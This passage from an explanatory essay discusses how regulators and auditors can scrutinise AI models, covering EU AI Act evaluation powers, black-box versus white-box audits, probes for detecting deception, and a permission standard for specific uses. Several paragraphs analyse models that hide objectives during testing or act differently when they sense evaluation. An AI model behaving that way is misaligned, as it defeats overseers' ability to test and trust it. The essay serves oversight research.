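EU officials can now look inside some AI models. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, as Claude can. The office may evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, or if it is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access, appoint independent experts, and fine a provider that refuses. Enforcement of the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026.

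*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules, lets the European Commission do much more than send prompts. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. With that access, experts could swap features inside a model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential.

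These powers wouldn't have helped CK, because they don't cover a specialised credit model and are meant for enforcing the Act and investigating large risks, not for checking one person's explanation. Access also doesn't guarantee an answer, since even Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight into only a minority of the prompts they traced.

### Whether auditors need to look inside

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, partly because an auditor who sees only outputs can't study a system's parts separately. If a chatbot declines to help with a crime, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its reply. The user sees the same refusal either way, but if someone removes the filter, the chatbot will keep refusing only if the model itself was refusing. They also argue that developers who know the tests can train a model to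 pass them without fixing the reasoning that caused the failures.

While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, according to Casper and colleagues. Google had a point, since the code that runs a neural network reveals little about the network's accuracy, but verifying an explanation of how the system works is a different task from verifying its performance.

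Their conclusion that more access allows more scrutiny is hard to dispute, because an auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test. But auditors may not use the extra access well, as the experiments with hidden behaviours showed, and it may not always point to a single mechanism.

Seth and Sankarapu, who work at Lexsi Labs, hold that behavioural evidence is enough to bound a model's bias or to show that it has some capability, but not to show that it has no hidden objective. They argue that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model without one.

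Their claim about bias seems to conflict with a warning from Casper and colleagues that a model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. The disagreement mostly disappears once we specify the test. If 60% of the women who apply earn over £40,000 and 60% of the men earn over £25,000, the model that requires those incomes approves 60% of each group and passes a comparison of approval rates. Changing only the sex on forms with an income of £30,000 exposes the discrimination from outputs alone.

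The argument about hidden objectives is correct if a model hides its objective perfectly, because passing any number of tests then doesn't change the odds that it has one. But a model may hide its objective imperfectly. If a test would expose half of all models with a hidden objective and never flags a model without one, a pass doubles the odds that the model has none. That is evidence, though far from proof. A pass is weaker evidence about real use if the model behaved differently because of signs that it was being tested.

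Internal tests can also give wrong results. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses but wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, such a probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. A probe trained on known kinds of deception might also miss a new kind. Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal methods aren't mature enough to close the gap alone. They propose adding these methods to voluntary testing before release, and limiting how much weight laws give to behavioural evidence.

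### Whether permission should depend on mechanism

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, think much of this debate is about the wrong question. They agree that evidence about mechanism can be valuable but reject making it the deciding condition for using a system. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains reach decisions, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

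Konrad and colleagues want permission to cover a specific use, because a system can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get one complex task right. They also cite a medical case in which researchers could find information about hazards inside a model, but this didn't make its answers safe. There was a 53-point gap between how well the model's internal activations revealed hazards and how well its answers reflected them.

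Their proposed standard has six parts: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for people to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each part $v_i$ of a deployment $d$ scores 1 if it is present and properly documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

$$VC_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

A system with five parts out of six therefore scores 0, and excellent accuracy can't make up for having no appeals process.

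This is a good answer to whether a use should be allowed, provided people can check the results. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof and a reliable program verifies it, nobody needs to know how the system found the proof. Loan decisions are harder to check. A bank learns whether the people it approves repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Unless it approves some of them at random, it can't verify the model's performance on the people who are most likely to ask for an explanation.

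The surgeon comparison also depends on monitoring that often doesn't exist. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found only 9.0% of the documents for US-approved AI medical devices included a forward-looking study of the device's performance after release.

Their standard doesn't establish whether an explanation is true, either. It requires that people can get reasons and appeal, and the suggested measure is a documented process with recorded response times and outcomes. A company could score 1 on that measure while giving people false reasons. CK used her right to complain, but the explanation she received still didn't fit the decision. Good evidence that a credit model predicts repayment may justify a bank in using the model, but that evidence can't show whether the bank gave a refused applicant the real reason.
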